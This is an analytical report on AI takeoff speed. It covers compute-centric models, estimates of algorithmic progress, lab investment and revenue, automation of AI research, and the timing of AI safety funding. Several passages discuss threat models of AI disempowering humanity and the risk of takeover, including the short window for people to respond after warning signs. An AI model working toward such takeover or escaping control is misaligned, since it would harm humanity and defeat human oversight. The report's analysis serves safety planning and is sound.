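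AI could avoid the second case by learning more from small experiments, but it would have to keep getting better at predicting what works in large models from what works in small ones. A fixed ability to extrapolate only multiplies the number of useful experiments by a constant, which doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's result. Chan and colleagues say that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and that further research could plausibly improve this. They also say that nobody has enough data to know whether experiments must grow as frontier models do.

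Training time is a separate obstacle. A large training run can take three months or more, which is as long as the eleventh doubling takes in the fast example above. Eth and Davidson think developers could work around this. Chan and colleagues suggest, for example, that developers could keep improving a model after its main training run instead of starting again. There is little direct evidence on how much a model could improve this way.

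### Tasks that still need people

In Davidson's 2023 model, AI takes over research tasks gradually, whereas much of the later work assumes that AI already does all of them. That assumption skips the question of whether the tasks still done by people will slow down the rest, which matters during takeoff.

Tadepalli returns to gradual automation. He objects to treating research as a single quantity that more workers can always supply, because that implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, AI gains capability by becoming able to do more kinds of research task, and efficiency by doing more work per chip on the tasks it can already do.

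An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, AI does an enormous amount of some tasks, but research still has to wait for people to do the others. The share of tasks AI can't do then limits research, as in the 2023 model. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so AI can do a little of everything but the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

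Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks to measure capability against, so Tadepalli uses task length instead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates from the human completion times of 96 METR tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. He credits a little under half of the trend to better software and the rest to more training compute, which an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips couldn't rely on.

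On these figures, capability is improving easily fast enough to sustain an explosion. Each doubling of cumulative research cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by about three-fifths and raises the ceiling about elevenfold. A twofold rise in the ceiling would be enough.

Whether efficiency would improve fast enough is much less certain, with the returns of 1.07 in the table. When Tadepalli drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published estimates and the data are too poor to support a precise figure.

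The calculation also leaves out experimental compute, so the 49% is better read as applying only if Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic result is wrong. And the calculation treats AI that is better than the best human researchers at choosing what to work on as merely more efficient at that task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives such "research taste" a prominent role in its 2025 takeoff forecast, and Tadepalli acknowledges that his model can't represent an explosion driven by it.

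His capability figure relies on the questionable assumption that length is the only thing that makes a task hard for AI, so a system that can do one eight-hour task can do them all. If some short tasks remain difficult for AI, such as judging whether an unexpected result is worth pursuing, the need for people to do them could slow research for much longer than the trend suggests.

### How strong is the loop in 2026?

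An economist at a laboratory might skip these estimates and ask how much more research each new model makes possible. Cunningham and colleagues take this approach. Better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which increases research effort, which produces better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration, with no growth in chips or human staff, if

return to research × rise in effort per unit of capability × rise in capability from better algorithms > 1

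They set the first term to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. For the third term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when its effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. The loop therefore needs each additional point to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

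To see how close AI was to this, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from AI. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The researchers think even that is very likely too high, partly because the survey relied on engineers' own impressions. Research effort also rises less than engineers' productivity when the work depends on other things.

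They conclude that the loop wasn't strong enough to sustain itself, but was probably getting stronger. At 9% per point, it was a little over half as strong as it needed to be. For the loop to reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research at least nine times as productive.

The margin is thinner than this suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted, not just the first stage of training. Using it in place of the threefold figure would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% implied by the survey. That 9% is also an average over 16 points, which can hide a recent change. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would be about 17% per point, enough to pass the original threshold.

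Other adjustments make an acceleration look further away. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may therefore have been growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return. The calculation is decent evidence that a runaway acceleration had not yet begun, but it is a poor guide to how far off one was.

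Forecasters had not thought an explosion likely either. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%.

### A burst of progress in some tasks

A laboratory's research could accelerate for a year or two and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that runs two steps, only one of which AI can improve. Even if that step comes to need a thousand times less computation, the total can't fall below what the other step needs. Some kinds of software also have little room to improve. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its use of the chip.

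AI research could also speed up without much change in other work. AI agents can quickly test whether a new algorithm is faster, which gives them a clear signal to learn from, while in biology they may have to wait for slow and noisy experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI can make up for this shortage in mathematics and coding by generating its own practice problems, but it is less clear whether this works elsewhere.

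Takeoff speed depends as much on whether better algorithms help AI with work outside research as on whether an explosion happens. Without that help, even a rapid acceleration in algorithmic progress would not shorten the path to Davidson's endpoint. If the remaining obstacle is data from hospitals or building sites, takeoff could still take many years even if AI research became ten times faster.

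Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to easily checked tasks is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They say it could still broaden, because a system set to improve benchmark scores might discover, for instance, a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples.

### Software alone or the whole economy

The 2023 model doesn't depend on a software intelligence explosion, because AI also improves chips and increases the money available to buy them. Davidson's papers with Eth and Houlden leave out both effects. The model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts when AI can fully automate AI research, so it also leaves out the partial automation that accounts for much of the acceleration in the 2023 model. But it covers the explosion in more detail, including how much faster progress becomes at the start, how much duplicated effort reduces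 the gain, and how much further software can improve.

These papers are therefore about what happens late in takeoff or after it. A high r makes them more alarming but doesn't prove that AI would go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in three years, and a low r doesn't rule that out.

In a 2026 working paper, Davidson, Houlden and the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek modelled economic growth together with research fields that help one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper found that if AI automates both software and hardware research fast enough, an explosion is possible in principle even though some tasks remain hard to automate. There is not yet good data on which tasks those will be.

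Economic growth could even be enough without automated research. More capable AI raises income, which pays for more chips to train even more capable AI. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, and ignoring the role of data, this loop sustains itself if each point on the capabilities index raises income by about 15%. That is at least imaginable for a single AI company, whose revenue can triple in a year, but a long way off for a whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

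This route is also slower, because companies have to earn the money and factories have to make the chips. If software research hit a bottleneck, AI could still speed up its own development, but only as fast as investment and construction allowed.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines compute-based AI development and gradual automation, which Davidson also modeled, with a model of economic growth. The main difference is in investment. Davidson used a fixed wake-up threshold, while GATE calculates investment from expected returns and makes it costly to adjust quickly, so spending can't jump overnight. GATE also assumes that tasks replace one another a little less easily, with an elasticity of 0.61 instead of about 0.67. With unlimited AI doing half of all tasks, that lowers the ceiling on output from 8 times to about 6 times.

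## How do the model's assumptions compare with events since 2023?

Nobody can yet test Davidson's main forecast, because AI may not have reached even the 20% mark where takeoff begins. His simulations gave a median date of 2038 for reaching that mark. It is easier to check his assumptions about how fast algorithms would improve, how fast investment would grow and what would trigger that investment, because there was evidence on each by late 2026.

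### Algorithms improved faster than he assumed

In Davidson's model, AI software doubles in efficiency every 2.5 years at first (about 32% a year) and every 2.2 years after wake-up. He knew this was cautious, because most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one to two years.

Most later estimates for language models are above even the fast end of that range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three similar ones. A 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was rising about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers from the falling price of running open models, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, that efficiency rises about threefold a year, which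 means it doubles in under eight months.

A newer estimate is about sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. To estimate the effect of compute alone, it compared Meta's LLaMA models, which come in families of several sizes trained in the same way. Within a family, multiplying compute by 2.7 adds about 0.168 points. The best models had been gaining about 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute could explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives a continuous growth rate of 177% a year, or roughly sixfold.

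The weak part is the 0.168 figure, an average over three families of four models each. One family alone implies fourfold progress, another implies twentyfold, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold.

Other estimates vary almost as widely, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates only 1.6-fold a year, holding data and model size fixed. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks how quickly later models reach an existing level of ability with less compute. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, since a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a better one. Eli Lifland, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, estimates 6.3-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives one researcher's best guess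 of tenfold when all stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

The same newsletter questions whether algorithms explain most of this. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At tenfold a year, the later model would be about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are not that different. The newsletter attributes much of the gain to better training data. Better data raises effective compute just as a better algorithm does, so leaving data out of his model made Davidson's rate too low.

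The higher rates may also overstate progress since 2020. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. GPT-3 was already a transformer in 2020, so Davidson's baseline includes that switch. In small training runs of about 1e16 FLOP, the paper finds that a decade of better algorithms might be worth only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 from hardware.

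Threefold a year is a reasonable middle figure, and it is still far above Davidson's. Much of his error came from underestimating how fast research labour would grow. He assumed that the human labour in software research would grow by 25% a year after wake-up, whereas Tadepalli uses about 140% a year for staff at the leading laboratories, a narrower group than the one Davidson had in mind. Tadepalli's estimate of the returns to research is close to Davidson's.

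### How close is the largest training run to the 20% mark?

xAI's Grok 4, from mid-2025, used about 5e26 FLOP, the most of any training run that Epoch AI knows of. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do a fifth of cognitive work would take 1e32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Comparing the two requires multiplying Grok 4's compute by the gain from five years of software progress.

The table's figures come from arithmetic, not a published estimate. At Davidson's rate, software efficiency doubles twice in five years, so Grok 4 counts as 4 × 5e26, or 2e27 effective FLOP. If efficiency triples every year instead, the multiplier is 3^5, or 243, which gives about 1e29 effective FLOP. The last column assumes that the physical compute used in the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020.

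| Software progress per year | Grok 4 in effective FLOP | How far short of 1e32 | When the largest run would reach 1e32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32-fold (Davidson) | 2e27 | 50,000 times | 2031 |
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 5e27 | 19,000 times | 2030 |
| 3-fold (*The Price of Progress*) | 1e29 | 800 times | start of 2028 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 4e30 | 26 times | mid-2026 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 5e31 | 2 times | late 2025 |

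All of these dates are well before 2038, including the one that uses Davidson's own software rate. But if his 1e32 figure is right, the milestone either passed last year or is five years away, depending entirely on what one assumes about software.

The faster rates of software improvement fit badly with his alternative forecast, in which the median requirement for AGI is 1e31. At tenfold a year, Grok 4 would have exceeded that median by a factor of five without being AGI. At sixfold, it would have fallen short by a factor of less than three, and the largest run would have passed the median a year later if the trend had continued. If software is improving that fast, the AGI requirement is probably above 1e31. Kokotajlo's lower guesses, 3e27 for the 20% mark and 3e29 for AGI, are even harder to reconcile with events. At threefold a year, Grok 4 far exceeded the first and reached more than a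 third of the second, and a run five times larger in mid-2026 would have passed both.

No one outside the labs knows whether such a run took place. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are scarce after early 2025.

Davidson expected effective compute, which includes software progress, to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year in the fast phase after wake-up. Fivefold annual growth in physical compute matches that rate by itself. Adding threefold annual growth from software brings the total to nearly 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, which would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in about 3.4 years. In Davidson's 2023 model, a crossing that fast required AI to automate much of the research. If both trends lasted, it would no longer require any extra speed-up from AI, but the trend in compute looks hard to sustain.

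### Investment woke up early

After wake-up, Davidson expected the world's spending on AI computation to double about every three years.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft now plan capital spending of $720–740 billion for 2026. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. That was also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. Their planned spending for 2026 is nearly twice the roughly $390 billion they would have reached by growing from that total at Davidson's rate.

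Capital spending only roughly tracks spending on computation, since it also includes land and buildings. But Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that most third-quarter spending went to chips and data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

His assumption about chip prices has held up much better. He expected computation per dollar to double about every three years at first, or 26% a year, and Epoch AI estimates that it has historically improved by about 30% a year for AI chips. But the price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in 2026 because demand was so strong.

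The money has not gone mainly into single, very large training runs. Poleg uses Epoch's data in *The price of the frontier* to show that the cost of the most expensive run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about twofold a year. Davidson's post-wake-up rates imply that it would multiply by between 2.5 and nearly 4 each year. Some larger runs may be secret. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI thinks the five best-resourced laboratories together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

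Davidson limited a single training run to a tenth of the computation the world can do in a year. Epoch estimates that the AI chips working at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million of NVIDIA's H100s. At roughly 1e15 operations a second each, they could do 5e29 operations in a year. A tenth of that is 5e28, about a hundred times the computation used to train Grok 4. This calculation gives too high a figure because chips rarely run at full speed, so training runs can grow by at most two orders of magnitude before reaching Davidson's limit. In 2022 he put the room for growth at three to four orders of magnitude and expected it to shrink to one or two by 2030, which happened about four years early. A sudden purchase of chips could therefore still speed up takeoff, but by less than in his original calculation.

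Fast growth in AI companies' compute may end for the reason Davidson gave. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep up fourfold annual growth, the world's capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch doubts that this is possible unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

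Investment is already straining companies' finances and suppliers. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over after investment in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later they were $45.2 billion short, Finance.ua reports. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late with capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Even so, Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

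### What revenue implies about the share of work AI can do

We can't tell from the table of training runs whether the 20% mark is close, because the 1e32 figure is itself a guess. Davidson also offered an economic measure, in which automating 1% of cognitive tasks should add about $0.5 trillion a year to the world economy. Automating 6%, his threshold for wake-up, would then add about $3 trillion a year, and automating 20% would add about $10 trillion.

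*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of over $40 billion by August 2026, three times its level a year before. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. Reuters later reported, citing one source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI was near $70 billion. If both reports are right, the two companies together earn about $135 billion a year. By Davidson's measure, that is 0.27% of cognitive work. It would have to rise 22-fold to reach the wake-up threshold and 74-fold to reach the 20% mark.

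Revenue understates what AI can do. It leaves out other AI companies, and customers pay less than the work is worth to them, or they wouldn't buy it. Davidson's measure also counts work that firms could readily hand over to AI but haven't. Prices are also falling. According to *The Price of Progress*, the price of a given level of benchmark performance has dropped by a factor of five to ten each year. If AI did only a fixed set of tasks, the revenue from them could shrink by 80% or more in a year even though AI could still do as much work.

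(Some revenue points the other way. People pay for chatbots as entertainment, and firms pay for trials that come to nothing.)

It's hard to say how large the correction should be. If AI could readily do ten times as much work as revenue implies, the share would be 2.7%, still below wake-up. For AI to have reached 20% already, revenue would have to understate its abilities by a factor of more than 70. That isn't impossible when abilities are growing much faster than firms can reorganise, but it counts against the bottom two rows of the table, where the largest run reaches 1e32 in 2025 or 2026. Either software is improving more slowly than sixfold a year or 1e32 is too low for 20% of the work. The threefold row, which points to about 2028, fits better with a market this size growing this fast. AI probably had not reached 20% by the end of 2026, and it could be a few years away from doing so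 rather than twelve.

The early surge in investment also fits the model poorly. NVIDIA's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, when the whole AI market was worth well under 1% of cognitive work by Davidson's estimate. His 6% threshold refers to what AI could do, not what it earns, so a defender could say that AI had already passed it. A simpler explanation is that investors acted on what they expected AI to become, which a fixed threshold can't represent. In his framework, earlier spending brings AGI forward but also uses up some of the spending growth he expected during takeoff, so its effect on the length of takeoff is less clear than its effect on when AGI arrives.

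### Longer thinking did replace some training

Davidson predicted that longer thinking could replace one to three orders of magnitude of training compute. He wrote this more than a year before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

The direction of that prediction was right. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that set a new record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They also found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. They date the change to about April 2024, some months before o1, so reasoning may not be the whole cause. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

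Their scores allow a rough check on the size of the effect. GPT-4o scores 1.77, and o1 scores 2.28 in its high-effort setting. The gap between the small versions of the two models is almost the same, at 1.66 against 2.16. Using the average for the LLaMA families, half a point on this scale corresponds to about a twentyfold increase in training compute. Using each family separately, the increase is between about twelvefold and seventyfold, or 1.1 to 1.8 orders of magnitude, which is within Davidson's range.

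This arithmetic overstates the effect of thinking, because part of the improvement came from the extra training in how to reason that OpenAI gave o1, and from other methods that improved in the meantime. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where long thought helps most, while Davidson's claim was about replacing people in all cognitive work. The gain cannot simply be added to the software rates above, because the sixfold estimate comes from a scale that already includes reasoning models.

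There may not be many more gains of this kind. Laboratories including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding reasoning training at the current rate for only one or two more years before running short of computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

### AI writes most of the code, but research has not doubled in speed

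AI laboratories have reported evidence that AI has begun to do part of the research on AI. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

Three months later, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its own pace. It also gave a broader measure than lines of code, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", which had risen from under 1% in February to 26%. As Tadepalli describes, Anthropic calculated this share by sorting its work into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time it takes and rating how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. It has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks it included.

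Davidson's equations help to reconcile these numbers. They imply that if AI took over 26% of research tasks, research effort would rise to between 1.35 and about 2.5 times its old level. If AI took over 80%, effort would rise to between 5 and 125 times its old level, which plainly has not happened. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to the share of research it does. Writing code is only one research task, and somebody still has to choose experiments, wait for chips and interpret the results.

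A pace that has not doubled is easily consistent with 26%, even if the true gain in effort was near the top of that range, because harder problems and a shortage of computing power for experiments limit what extra effort can achieve. "Leading" a task under human supervision is also less than taking it over, so 26% may be too high to use in the equation. The result is compatible with Davidson's model but is a weak test of it, because in the model most of AI's help comes later.

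How quickly the share rises matters more for Davidson's forecast. It rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and if it kept rising at anything like that rate, the model would predict an obvious acceleration within a year or so. Outsiders would have trouble confirming one. METR published an independent assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic on 5 November 2026, but its estimate is subjective, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a summary by Globaia. METR's figure for the trend in Anthropic's benchmark results was higher than the company's published one, mainly because METR could include newer, unreleased models.

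## Why would a fast takeoff make a funder act sooner?

A funder can usually wait until a danger is clear and then pay people to deal with it. If takeoff is fast, there may not be time for that. The argument has four premises:

1. AI will go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to being able to do all of it in about three years.
2. Clear signs of danger will appear only some way into that period.
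3. Training researchers, changing institutions and finishing difficult research will take longer than the time that is left by then.
4. Work done before takeoff will still be useful once it starts.

If all of these are true, the funder has to pay for the work before most people can see a reason for it. The main argument for waiting is that early work often turns out not to be useful.

### How much of the three years is usable?

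In his strongest case for a fast takeoff, Davidson argues that people may have less time to react than the period he measures. He thinks AI that could give a clear warning about alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) will probably arrive after the 20% mark, and the warnings themselves would come later still. He also thinks AI that could kill everyone if misaligned will probably arrive before the 100% mark.

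Davidson's simple example of automation, in which progress speeds up as people have less of the work left to do, gives a rough idea of the time lost. Suppose takeoff lasts three years and the first clear warning comes about 16 months in, when AI can do 40% of cognitive tasks. Davidson expects AI to be able to do more than 60% of tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. In the example it reaches 60% nine months before the end and 85% only five or six weeks before. Governments and laboratories would have between about 11 and 19 months to respond. The 40% is an invented figure, but a late warning clearly shortens that time more than an early danger does, because AI becomes able to do the last tasks so quickly.

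The economic signs could also come late. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would still be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when a system able to disempower humanity appeared. For example, a laboratory might use its best system to improve AI instead of selling it. He didn't give a higher probability because companies will be trying hard to make money from AI, and other people will be trying to stop it from taking control. He called this estimate the least robust of his probabilities.

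Even the full three years would be short for most institutions. Davidson notes that firms typically take decades to reorganise around a new technology, and newcomers to AI research may need years to contribute at the cutting edge. A student who first heard about the problem when AI reached 20% could still be working on a doctorate when it reached 100%.

### Early work matters most if few others will do it

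Takeoff speed also affects who does the safety research. In a 2022 post, *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it did when he was writing, so the people who are already worried do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems show up first in weaker systems, and industry works on them. He had come to think, for instance, that companies would use existing AI to help check new AI even if safety researchers didn't urge them to. A funder who expects a slow takeoff should therefore look for the problems that companies will neglect.

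Cotton-Barratt and Ord make a related argument about the value of extra research. They use "takeoff" for the period after human-level AI, but their reasoning depends only on how long people have to study the danger directly. If people have years, public concern might produce hundreds of times as much safety work as came before, so a project funded early adds little to the total. If they have only weeks, early projects make up most of the total.

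This gives a funder reason to prepare for a fast takeoff even if it thinks a slow one is more likely. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 25%, and early research does ten times as much good in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, then 77% of the expected benefit comes from the fast case. The conclusion fails if alignment is so hard that nothing would work in the time available. When a reader raised this objection, the reply was that the adjustment for it should be modest, because nobody has robust evidence about how hard the problem is.

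Cotton-Barratt and Ord also warn against assuming a fast takeoff when choosing an overall strategy. Some choices affect how fast takeoff will be, and they think funders and researchers should generally try to make it slower.

### The date matters more than the length

Davidson's results can be used to compare the effect of two inputs on a funder's deadline. Subtracting the median takeoff from the median date for full automation puts the 20% mark around 2040 in his main run and around 2032 in the run with lower training requirements. (This is only a rough guide, since the model's own median for the main run is 2038.)

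Changing the assumed training requirement therefore moves the start of takeoff by about eight years but changes its length by only about one. When Davidson published in mid-2023, a funder who accepted the main run could expect roughly 17 years to prepare, and one who accepted the lower requirement could expect less than nine.

A faster takeoff can even give a funder more time to prepare. Davidson found that if the training requirement stays the same, making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years, so the 20% mark comes five years later. A funder that revised its forecast this way would expect five more years before takeoff and two fewer during it. It would have to finish more of the work before takeoff, but it wouldn't necessarily have to start sooner.

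Lower training requirements are worse for the funder because they make takeoff both earlier and faster. With his usual median requirement of 1e36 FLOP, Davidson gave about a 25% chance to a takeoff shorter than a year and 50% to one shorter than three years. With a median of 1e31 FLOP, he would have given 40% and 70%.

By late 2026, the evidence on software progress and revenue suggested that the 20% mark could be only a few years away. The timing of that mark affects when a grant has to produce results far more than whether takeoff lasts two years or four.

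### Reasons to wait

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord explained why early research can have little value. People are "nearsighted" about the future, so someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may learn that a different risk was more important, that they had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

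Other early work avoids this problem. Recruiting people, raising money, gaining political influence and finding a better strategy all create resources that can be used for whatever turns out to matter. Ord thought an hour spent on growth or strategy could plausibly be worth ten times as much early on as later. He made an exception for research that has to proceed in stages, because adding people at the end can't replace a missing stage. He was unsure how many years ahead such research needs to start.

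His advice depended on having plenty of time. He relied on surveys that put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, and he recommended putting more emphasis on growth and strategy for about a decade, then doing more direct research. That decade ended in 2024. The argument for growth also weakens quickly as human-level AI gets closer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, to which many AI safety donors belong, at 10% to 25% a year. Resources growing at those rates would multiply by between 4 and 28 over 15 years, but only by between 1.6 and 3 over five years.

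A separate argument for waiting is that research may be more useful during takeoff, when people can study advanced systems directly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lays out the case, which it associates with OpenAI's Sam Altman, for giving up time before takeoff to get more time during it. Davidson's model suggests that, with the same training requirement, making takeoff two years longer leaves five fewer years to prepare beforehand. The trade is therefore worthwhile only if a year during takeoff is worth at least two and a half years before it. That ratio is not extreme if Ord is right about how much early research is wasted.

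Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about developing AI. For many settings of his models, the best strategy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He doesn't discuss grants, but a funder who expected such a pause would want money left for it.

### Models of when to spend

Two models use these considerations to calculate how fast donors should spend. In the simpler one, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, donors start with a fixed amount of money and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, investing the rest. If AGI arrives before they have done enough research, everyone dies. Otherwise, they can enjoy whatever money is left. If the median date for AGI is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3% of their money a year. If the median is only ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first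 decade. If it is a century away, they should spend nothing for the first 50 years.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, recommend spending much faster. They imagine a single funder who controls all the community's money for AI safety and divides it between research and influence over AI developers. The funder tries to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. That chance follows an S-shaped curve, so the first and last efforts achieve little, while those in the middle achieve a lot. The table shows the average share of its money the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

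| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The figures for the hard cases vary by a few percentage points between passages. Cook and Corlouer thought the community was spending at most 3% a year. If the problem is hard and AGI is far off, the funder does best to save until it can afford enough work to reach the steep part of the curve, but it can't wait for its savings to grow if AGI is close.

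Much of the disagreement between the two models comes from how they value leftover money. Cook and Corlouer give it no value, while the simpler model gives it some. An earlier draft of the simpler model also gave it none, and sometimes spent the entire budget at once. A funder that also supports global health or animal welfare has good uses for money it doesn't spend on AI, so the highest spending rates in the table are probably too high for it.

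The inputs are also shaky. Cook chose about 40 of them and says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". He assumed that saved money would grow by 20% a year at first, based partly on an estimate that the community had $32.3 billion. The estimate included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. Without his fortune, the same method gives growth of only 6% or 7%. When Cook and Corlouer tried slower growth, the best spending rate fell but stayed above what the community was spending.

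Neither model includes the length of takeoff. The closest thing is a "fire alarm" in Cook and Corlouer's model, when the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and has a last chance to spend. The rates in the table assume no alarm. An alarm that lets the funder spend a tenth of its money over six months improves the result by 36%, and one that lets it spend a fifth over a year improves it by 56%.

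Unexpectedly, an alarm also raises the best rate of spending *before* it goes off. This counts against the simple argument that a funder with less warning should spend sooner. The S-shaped curve may explain this, since last-minute money achieves more if earlier work has already brought the funder close to the steep part. In both models, a nearer date is a much clearer reason to spend quickly than a lack of warning.

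Neither model handles a shortage of good projects well. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that funders seemed to have too few people to assess grants and too few large projects worth funding. In the simpler model, money turns into research instantly. When a reader suggested that the real shortage was of people, its author tried modelling labour like money, with recruitment expanding the workforce by 20% a year. With a median date of 2050, the model's optimal plan was for everyone to work on recruitment until 2050.

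### Which grants each view favours

If takeoff will start soon and go quickly, the best grants go to people who can begin at once. These include experienced safety researchers, policy specialists who already know the officials they need to persuade, and teams making detailed plans to reduce risk with existing techniques. A programme for school pupils would produce results too late.

If takeoff will be fast but is 15 years away, there is time to train those people from scratch. Doctoral scholarships, new research institutes and research that needs many successive steps make sense if they produce results before takeoff begins. With that much time, Forethought also sees more value in outreach to students, a safety research community in China, and candidates for junior political offices who might later reach senior ones.

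A slow takeoff favours keeping more money in reserve. The funder could pay for research on dangerous systems once they exist and fill the gaps industry leaves. It might also be able to hire AI workers. Forethought points out that once AI can do a job, a funder can run as many copies as it can afford without recruiting anyone, so it could put a very large sum to use quickly.

That is one reason Forethought thinks large funders may have more influence if AI research is fully automated around 2035 than if it happens by the end of 2027. It doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by 2027. It also estimates, in a self-described rough research note, that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% better in the 2035 case, partly because power would be less likely to end up in a few hands. If the two dates were equally likely, a grant aimed at 2027 would therefore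 have to reduce the risk of takeover by up to one and a half times as much to do equal good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly achieve that through direct work, but that it would be harder for someone who mainly has money to offer.

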